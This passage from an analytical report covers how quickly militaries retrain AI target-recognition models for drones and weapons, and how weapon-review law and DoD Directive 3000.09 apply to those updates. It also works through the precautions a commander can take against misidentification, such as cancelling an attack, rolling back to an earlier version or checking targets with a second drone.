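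Mines suit this kind of updating because they don't change their appearance once they are in the water, and a search that takes months leaves time for an update that takes a week. But the seabed can make them hard to recognise. In Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, the Navy invited proposals for adaptive recognisers because, it said, existing ones could not tell targets from the clutter caused by marine life. A quick update with pictures of Iranian mines would not by itself solve that problem.

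### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine has more recent images of potential drone targets than any laboratory could stage. Its Avengers Labs platform holds more than five million annotated frames from almost five years of fighting. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the government opened the platform to British companies in September 2026. Around 30 Ukrainian defence companies use it, and the agreement with Britain lets up to 12 British companies join them, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which summarises a New York Times report. Companies pay nothing but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army.

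A second collection, Brave1 Dataroom, mainly covers drones and other aerial targets, filmed by ordinary and thermal cameras in different weather. *Development of interceptor drones*, a Ukrainian news report from June 2026, cites the defence ministry as saying that more than 100 companies had gained access. They use it mainly to train interceptors against Russian attack drones such as the Shahed. Hasty updates are also easiest to justify for interceptors.

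Головне в Україні's *Україна відкрила союзникам унікальну базу з п’яти мільйонів бойових відео*, a fuller summary of the New York Times report, says that Avengers Labs, where companies train their models, runs on an encrypted cloud service outside Ukraine. A company chooses a category, such as tanks in winter or trucks at night, and trains its model on thousands or tens of thousands of images inside a closed system, without seeing the footage. The platform scores the model by its false alarms and missed targets. The company can then install the model on a drone's computer, where the operator may see "tanks" as a menu option.

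Such a library could supply the pictures of tanks and trucks that a local repair needs to prevent forgetting. But the categories that Fakti.bg lists are all military, so the library is less useful for finding out what else a model will fire at, unless it also contains correctly labeled tractors, ambulances and buses.

These figures measure how much data Ukraine has and how many companies use it, but not how quickly developers can update a drone's software to recognise a newly painted truck. Livingstone reports that Ukraine releases the data after a delay, which protects current operations but means that a company relying on the platform alone would be late to see this week's camouflage. Ukrainian developers who work directly with drone units may get pictures sooner. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reported in June that pilots still fly most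 of the drones. A pilot can therefore often make up for recognition software that is a few weeks out of date.

### Updates during the war in Iran

American officers have described two quick software changes from the 2026 war in Iran, neither of which clearly involved retraining a weapon's model. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who manages the Navy's shipboard combat systems, said in April that his office had sent improvements to ships already at sea. His main example was defence against drones, according to *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026). He said the Navy had found a gap, experimented, won the crews' confidence and delivered a new capability while the ships were deployed. Dickinson credited automated testing and virtual copies of the ships' systems, and said the Navy had not lowered its safety standards. He gave no times or test results.

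The other change came from a small team in Air Force Special Operations Command. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the command, told senators in May that the team realised on the first day of the war that its Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. The team used AI tools to turn top secret warnings into a form crews were cleared to see. Military Times' *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (2026) reports that this took two or three seconds, instead of the 20 to 30 minutes people had needed.

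Conley's tool relays information and does not choose targets, so it is not an AI weapon algorithm. But it is evidence against the claim that a fighting unit never has the skill to change its own software. The unit had specialists, and the war made their work urgent. Conley said data showed the tool had saved many aircraft, but he did not release the data. Iran had reportedly destroyed about 24 Reapers by then, and it is hard to know how many it would have destroyed without the tool.

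### Companies that promise hours

Two companies say they can retrain recognition models in less than the few days the Navy takes. In April 2026 Striveworks (2026), a Texas firm, announced that it had kept AI working on several Navy vessels at once and delivered retrained models at a speed "measured in hours". The models identified and tracked targets and estimated their distance from a single camera, and the company moved them between vessels with different sensors.

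The announcement quotes the company's chief executive but nobody from the Navy. It omits the number of vessels, the kinds of target, any measure of accuracy before and after retraining, and when the three hours began. Three hours would be remarkable if it covered everything from the first wrong label to a tested model on every ship, but ordinary if it covered only computer time after someone had collected and labelled the pictures. The event was also a demonstration, in which nobody was shooting at the ships or jamming their radios.

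Scaleout, the Swedish company that wants to issue several versions in one day, has worked with military partners, but its demonstrations came before any NATO procurement order or use in combat, according to Tom's Hardware. In the Swedish Air Force trial, the ground computer that lost its connection was in a laboratory in Uppsala, while the one at the air base had a stable link. This is a sensible way to test how software handles a broken link, but it is less like conditions at a command post near the front, where the same attack might cut the link and the power and leave the post short of people to label pictures.

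The US Army claims less for its own work. The drone software that its research centre adapted with an operational unit has not yet had its live flight test, which is planned for Yuma, Arizona. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the centre, told ExecutiveGov that working with soldiers helps its staff "see what works for rapid AiTR [aided target recognition] adaptation".

### Has anyone retrained a model during an engagement?

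None of these cases shows an AI weapon's algorithm being audited and modified in the field during combat. The fastest changes to a model's weights took hours in a demonstration, according to a company's account, and about a day in Maven.

| What changed | Where people made the change | Reported time | Shortest timescale it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's confidence slider | At the analyst's screen | Not given, but a slider takes seconds | Engagement |
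| Radar libraries | Mostly in Florida | Three hours or less for over half of 70 systems | Mission |
| Striveworks' models | Not stated | Hours | Mission, if the claim holds in combat |
| Maven's weights | Outside the theatre | A day or less | Campaign |
| Weights for mine recognition | Not stated | A few days | Campaign |
| Patriot's code | Alabama | Five days, plus ten for delivery | Campaign |

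A Scaleout demonstration and the air force trial do not show that a model learned during an attack. In the demonstration, a drone searched for an armoured vehicle, chose it and struck it in under 320 seconds, using a model that engineers had trained beforehand. In the air force trial, the disconnected computer continued "active learning", which usually means choosing which pictures a person should label next and need not change the model's weights. Scaleout's chief executive told TechRadar that a disconnected computer keeps using its "last approved model".

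Retraining during an engagement would have little use, because a crew with enough time to collect labelled pictures of the object in front of them could instead look at it and call off the attack.

On the scale of a campaign, these cases do answer the sceptics' point that the enemy will have changed its camouflage before the new version arrives. Suppose that the enemy changes the look of its vehicles every $C$ days, and that a new version takes $U$ days to reach the drones. The share of the time in which the drones are out of date is then

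$$\frac{U}{C} \quad \text{if } U < C, \text{ and otherwise all of it}$$

If the enemy repaints every 14 days, drones updated on the Navy's old six-month cycle would never catch up. A six-day cycle would leave them out of date 43% of the time, and Maven's one-day cycle only 7%. $U$ is counted from the day the enemy repaints, so a unit that takes a week to notice adds seven days to it. With a one-day update, noticing the change quickly matters more than training faster.

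### Did faster updates come with test results?

Accuracy figures are much scarcer than speed figures. Maven's rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% is the only public comparison here between an earlier and a later version in real use, and it doesn't include the number of objects checked.

The other figure comes from Ukraine. The head of a company that trained a combat model on Avengers Labs told the New York Times that false signals were below 5% during training. This could mean that less than 5% of the model's flags were false, or that it flagged less than 5% of the civilian objects. In the earlier invented test, the drone photographed 20 military and 980 civilian objects and found 18 of the military ones. If 5% of its flags were false, it would have flagged about one civilian object. If it flagged 5% of the civilian objects, it would have flagged 49, and nearly three quarters of all its flags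 would have been wrong. In either case, the figure describes training, and the drone may later encounter different fields and vehicles.

Armed forces may have better results that they keep secret for good reason. If an army published a high miss rate for painted trucks, for example, the enemy would paint more of them. But a ministry could release some evidence without helping the enemy, such as how many new versions failed their tests or how often a unit had to go back to the old one. These numbers would be informative because the public accounts contain only successes. Government Executive compares Maven's six refinements to a phone application that gets better with each daily update. Retraining often breaks something that used to work, so it would be surprising if all six had been improvements, and an army that never withdrew a version may not have been checking for such failures.

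## What must be settled before deployment, and what is left to the commander?

A commander who receives an updated drone on the morning of an attack cannot repeat the developers' tests and may never see the results, so someone else must already have judged the weapon. But testers in June could not have known that farmers would be ploughing beside a particular road in October. The law of armed conflict therefore requires one judgement about the weapon and another about each attack.

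Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this a weapon review. Boothby, the retired Royal Air Force lawyer, explains in a Lieber Institute article that reviewers usually consider how the state intends to use the weapon and need not consider other uses. A drone meant for open country could therefore pass review without anyone checking how it behaves in a town. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

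Article 57 applies to each attack. The people who plan or decide on it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A state cannot fulfill these duties in advance, because what they require depends on who is in the field that day, what other weapons are available and how much the target matters.

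### How much can a commander take on trust?

The traditional view is that states should not acquire unlawful weapons, so commanders can be confident that the weapons they receive are lawful. Boothby extends this view to AI, including systems that nobody can fully explain. He thinks a commander may assume that an issued system is lawful to use within the limits set by the weapon review and the accompanying instructions. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it for graver uses. He imagines a scale from zero to ten on which a decision to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten. Such a scale would require a way to measure trustworthiness, and he does not propose one.

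The objection is that a commander cannot judge a particular attack if the system is opaque. Kwik and Van Engers made a version of this argument, writing that commanders cannot weigh civilian harm if they cannot foresee what a weapon will do. A review that finds a drone lawful against armoured vehicles in open country cannot establish that the drone will tell them apart from tractors crossing the area at the time of a particular attack.

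How serious this objection is depends largely on what the instructions contain. If they say only "approved against armoured vehicles in open country", the commander can assume that the drone is a lawful weapon but has no basis for estimating harm. Suppose they also state that in daylight, on dry ground and from 200 to 400 metres up, the drone found 90% of armoured vehicles and mislabelled 9% of tractors. The commander can then estimate the false alarms, as in the earlier example with 40 tractors, and make the judgement that Article 57 requires, even though the model is just as opaque.

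If it rained overnight, the dry-ground figure may be wrong, and no one there can tell by how much. If the instructions limited the drone to dry ground, the commander can no longer rely on Boothby's assumption. If they didn't cover ground conditions, the commander may be within the stated limits and still have good reason to doubt the drone.

A proposal called Iterative Assessment would narrow this gap by repeating the judgement throughout a weapon's use. In the tractor example, the crew could check 30 of the tractors the drone saw on its first day. If the true error rate were 9%, the crew would have only about a 5% chance of finding six or more mislabelled. Six errors would therefore be a good reason to tighten the limits before the next flight, whatever the review had concluded.

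Loosening the limits on the same basis would be riskier. Even if a drone labeled ten tractors in a row correctly, its error rate could still be 25%, since a drone with that error rate would do so about one time in eighteen. It may also be impossible to establish after a strike what the objects were.

### When does a change need a new review?

Changing how a state uses a weapon can be as important as changing the weapon. Boothby writes that further legal advice is needed if the intended circumstances or manner of use change, which could happen without any change to the software. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapon reviews also covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. Small changes to a learned model's weights can do great damage, so the size of a modification is a worse criterion than whether the weapon now attacks different things, in different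 places, or with different errors.

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that after a system has passed its initial operational tests, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). This is to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. The word "appropriate" leaves the amount of testing to officials, who could reasonably ask for a few hours of automated tests after a minor repair and weeks of test flights after a major one.

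The same directive also requires testers to confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before most autonomous weapons enter service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An army that follows this policy therefore needs to prepare, before deployment, the tools, test pictures and keys that a model retrained in wartime will need.

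Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive does not define "substantially", but the table gives a plausible reading for a drone that is already approved to attack armoured vehicles by itself in open country.

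| Change | New senior approval? |
|---|---|
| Raise the confidence threshold | No |
| Retrain the model to recognise tractors with raised loaders | Probably not, if tests find no other large change |
| Add supply trucks to the target types | Probably, because the targets differ |
| Retrain the model for use in towns | Probably, because the environment differs |

The effort a change takes is a poor guide to the approval it needs. Suppose another drone has approval only for attacks in which an operator selects each vehicle. The directive classes it as semi-autonomous, so it did not need the senior officials' approval. If the crew switch off the confirmation step, the drone selects its own targets and becomes an autonomous weapon. Choosing "armoured vehicles" from a menu does not count as selecting them, because the directive distinguishes a specific group of targets from a general class. Switching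 off the step may take only one tick in a menu, but it could require approval from three of the department's most senior officials. A week of retraining might not require it. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region, must prevent any such modification that lacks this approval. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the requirement.

Legal review is a separate requirement that applies to the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of these weapons. The directive sets no minimum size for a modification, so a cautious lawyer could ask to see every retrained version.

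Learning during use makes it hard to say which weapon the lawyers reviewed. Tim McFarland and Zena Assaad (2023) argue that learning after deployment greatly complicates legal review. If a drone learns from each rejected label, and operators reject 30 a day, its model will have changed 30 times after one day of use. No lawyer or tester could examine every change before the next attack. They could approve limits on the learning instead, but they would need evidence that every model the drone could reach within those limits is acceptable. It is much easier to have the drone save the rejected labels for someone to use in retraining.

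Rules on who writes the software may also delay a repair. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers may not put non-public code into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. Under these rules, a crew could not simply paste the drone's code into a commercial chatbot and install the answer.

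These rules work only if somebody notices that a system needs new tests. The directive calls for monitoring to detect changes in a system's design or surroundings. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October GAO audit in which three of ten officials didn't know whether their AI projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment. The audit covered ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. The office that promotes the department's responsible AI guidelines also has little capacity to help. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

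### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

The rules described above are those of 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The revision was still pending in July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline and what, if anything, has changed.

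The order requires the revised directive to fit a policy under which AI systems are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllable means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. The policy also calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If the revised directive applies this to weapons, a supplier could still send an overnight repair for the tractor fault, but an official would have to approve it before the drones used it.

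The order also requires an annual review of the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Annual reviews would suit a technology that changes quickly, but a weapon approved under one year's rules might need a modification under the next year's.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth about a rapid rewrite of the directive, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgement. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to put reliability first, but thought Congress should legislate to keep human judgement central. The Senate's defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law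 and require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

A department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been "in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive's 2023 text requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The commander may therefore exercise no further judgement after launch. The targeting doctrine that the American military revised in April 2026 goes further, stating that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

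### Faster reviews for counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has already shortened reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. These details come from *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, which appears to reprint the department's announcement.

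Whether new weights count as a material change determines whether a retrained recogniser needs a new safety review. Without one, an interceptor could receive a recogniser that might no longer be able to tell a drone from a light aircraft. But if every update needs a review, the review could take longer than the retraining. If an enemy changes the look of its drones every 14 days, adding ten days of legal review to a one-day update would raise the share of time that interceptors are out of date from 7% to 79%. Lawyers could avoid most of that delay by approving the retraining process and its test in advance, then examining only versions that fail the test or go beyond the approved use.

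*Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, from ExecutiveGov, reports that under the memorandum officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and to reuse approvals from other parts of the government. A time-limited approval is sensible for a recogniser whose test results will soon be out of date. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, which gives officials a reason to approve doubtful requests. This pressure to approve is easier to defend for interceptors than it would be for drones that hunt vehicles.

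A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, kept the emphasis on speed. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The corrected copy also omits a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a review before fielding.

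International rules are unlikely to settle these questions soon. At talks in Geneva in November 2026, more than 120 countries agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may be binding or voluntary. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but that the talks required consensus and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a binding text within a year. It also wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people, which would take some decisions away from commanders. Until states agree, Articles 36 and 57 bind the parties to the protocol, and each country decides for itself when an update needs a review.

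### What users can do without opening the model

A commander who doubts the drone can act immediately, whatever the reviewers decide. None of the measures in the table requires access to the weights or an explanation of the fault, but each depends on something that developers or planners provided earlier.

| Measure | What must already exist | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the attack | A working link and an abort command | The link is down, or the weapon is too close to stop |
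| Switch off the recogniser | A way to fly or aim without it | The unit has no other defence against a fast attack |
| Narrow the permitted area | A map setting and reliable navigation | Jamming or false signals mislead the drone about its position |
| Remove a target type | A separate setting for each type | The mission is to attack that type |
| Demand a second source | Another sensor or observer | Both sources share the same mistake |
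| Go back to an earlier version | A stored copy that the drone will accept | The earlier version has the same fault |

A crew loses less by switching off the recogniser when a pilot can fly the drone by hand, as most Ukrainian pilots still do. The directive requires clear procedures for turning functions on and off, and feedback on what the system is doing. The crew need both, because a pilot who thinks the recogniser is off while it is still steering may be worse off than one who left it on.

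When a fault first appears after an update, going back to an earlier version is often the quickest repair. The earlier version has already been tested and reviewed, so returning to it should raise no new legal question if the present use is still within that version's limits. But some devices block older software so that an attacker can't reinstall a version with a known security hole. If the drone's designers chose that protection, they also need to give the army a safe way around it.

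A second source helps only if it could have disagreed with the first. A heat camera on another drone might show that a tractor's engine is in the wrong place for a tank, and an observer might see the farmer. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A second system using the same data would also have given the wrong answer. A recent picture of the building, or somebody who knew the town, might have revealed the mistake.

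### Warnings of unfamiliar input

Software can also warn users that an object is unlike those in the training pictures. The recogniser's confidence is not enough for this, because the softmax formula compares the classes' scores only with one another. Suppose a strange vehicle's raw scores are two points lower than the tractor's in every class, so that "armoured vehicle" gets 0.9 instead of 2.9. None of the classes fits the vehicle well, but the recogniser's confidence is still 0.80, the same as for the tractor.

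One common type of warning uses the overall level of the raw scores, $z_j$:

$$S = \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The tractor gets $S = 3.1$ and the strange vehicle 1.1. If the software warns whenever $S$ is below 2, it flags the strange vehicle but not the tractor. This is correct for a warning about unfamiliar input, since the model had seen many tractors in training, but it doesn't help the farmer. Other methods measure how far the numbers inside the model are from those produced by the training pictures, and they too can miss an error on a familiar-looking object.

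Every such warning has two error rates, one for the unfamiliar objects it misses and one for the familiar objects it flags. Suppose a drone sees 200 objects a day, of which 10 are unfamiliar.

| Warning limit | Unfamiliar objects flagged | Familiar objects flagged | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 of 10 | 9.5 of 190 | 42% |
| Sensitive | 9 of 10 | 38 of 190 | 19% |

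These invented figures illustrate a real trade-off. The sensitive limit gives a crew 47 warnings a day, and the crew soon learns that four in five are false. The strict limit lets three unfamiliar objects pass without a warning. Testers can measure both rates only on the unfamiliar objects they thought to include, so they don't know how either limit will perform on camouflage that first appears next month.

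Boothby wants testers to establish whether a system reliably alerts its operator when hacking, corrupted software or anything else stops it from working as designed. He also points out that a system can work as designed and still do its task incorrectly. The tractor is an example of this, so even a perfect fault alarm would not go off. Users should stop and check when a warning appears, but they should not take the lack of a warning as permission to fire.

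### The tractor as a commander's decision

Suppose again that a commander expects five armoured vehicles and 40 tractors in the area during the day, and that the drone performs as it did in its tests. Four of the armoured vehicles but only six of the tractors will use the main road. A second drone with a heat camera can check each flag. It confirms 85% of the real armoured vehicles and wrongly confirms 10% of the mislabelled tractors.

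| Option | Armoured vehicles attacked | Tractors attacked | Share of attacks that hit tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, no check | 4.5 | 3.6 | 44% |
| Road only, no check | 3.6 | 0.54 | 13% |
| Whole area, second drone | 3.8 | 0.36 | 9% |
| Road only, second drone | 3.1 | 0.05 | 2% |

Using both precautions means attacking 1.4 fewer armoured vehicles and about 3.5 fewer tractors, each tractor probably with a driver. Article 57 requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, so if the second drone is available, attacking without it is very hard to justify. Whether the commander should also limit the attack to the road is less clear. An armoured vehicle that gets through may kill soldiers, but the commander may have another way to stop it, such as a missile crew who can see what they are firing at. Raising the threshold would also reduce the number of tractors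 attacked, but more armoured vehicles would be missed everywhere.

The commander should also ask how much the answer depends on the 9% error rate. Suppose rain has doubled it to 18%. Without a check, tractors would then make up 23% of the attacks on the road instead of 13%. With the second drone, they would still make up only about 3%, provided that wet ground doesn't confuse the heat camera too. This makes the second drone especially useful when the commander can't measure the error rate that morning.

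The commander can do this arithmetic without knowing machine learning, but somebody must first have supplied the test figures and trained the commander to use them. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops need to understand AI systems' limits and recognise when it may be inappropriate to delegate a decision to a machine. In this case, the commander could reasonably delegate the search to the drone, but not the final choice of target.

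### After launch

Once the drone is in the air, the commander's options narrow quickly. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers that distance in about 17 seconds. An operator with a clear picture and a working link could see that the target is a tractor and abort in that time. Without a link, the operator can't do either, so the duty to cancel an attack on a civilian target has no practical effect.

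Someone therefore has to decide before launch what the drone will do if it loses contact. Abandoning the attack protects tractors but lets an enemy with a jammer stop every drone. If the drone continues instead, jamming won't stop it, but nobody can cancel the attack. The directive requires weapons to end an engagement or ask for more input if they can't complete it within the intended time and area. This limits when and where a drone can make a mistake, but it could still attack a tractor within those limits.

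The area limit also depends on navigation. If false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position by 300 metres, the drone may treat a farmyard 200 metres from the road as inside the permitted strip. A commander who expects such interference could leave a wider margin around the farms or, if the drone can do it, have it compare the ground below with stored images.

Even a careful check before launch is soon out of date. Suppose an observer reports that the road is empty and the nearest tractor is in a yard two kilometres away. At 15 kilometres an hour, that tractor could reach the road in eight minutes. If the drone takes 12 minutes to get there and nobody can contact it on the way, the report can't establish that the road is still empty when the drone arrives. The commander would need to launch from closer, keep the tractors off the road, or use a weapon that somebody can still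 call off.
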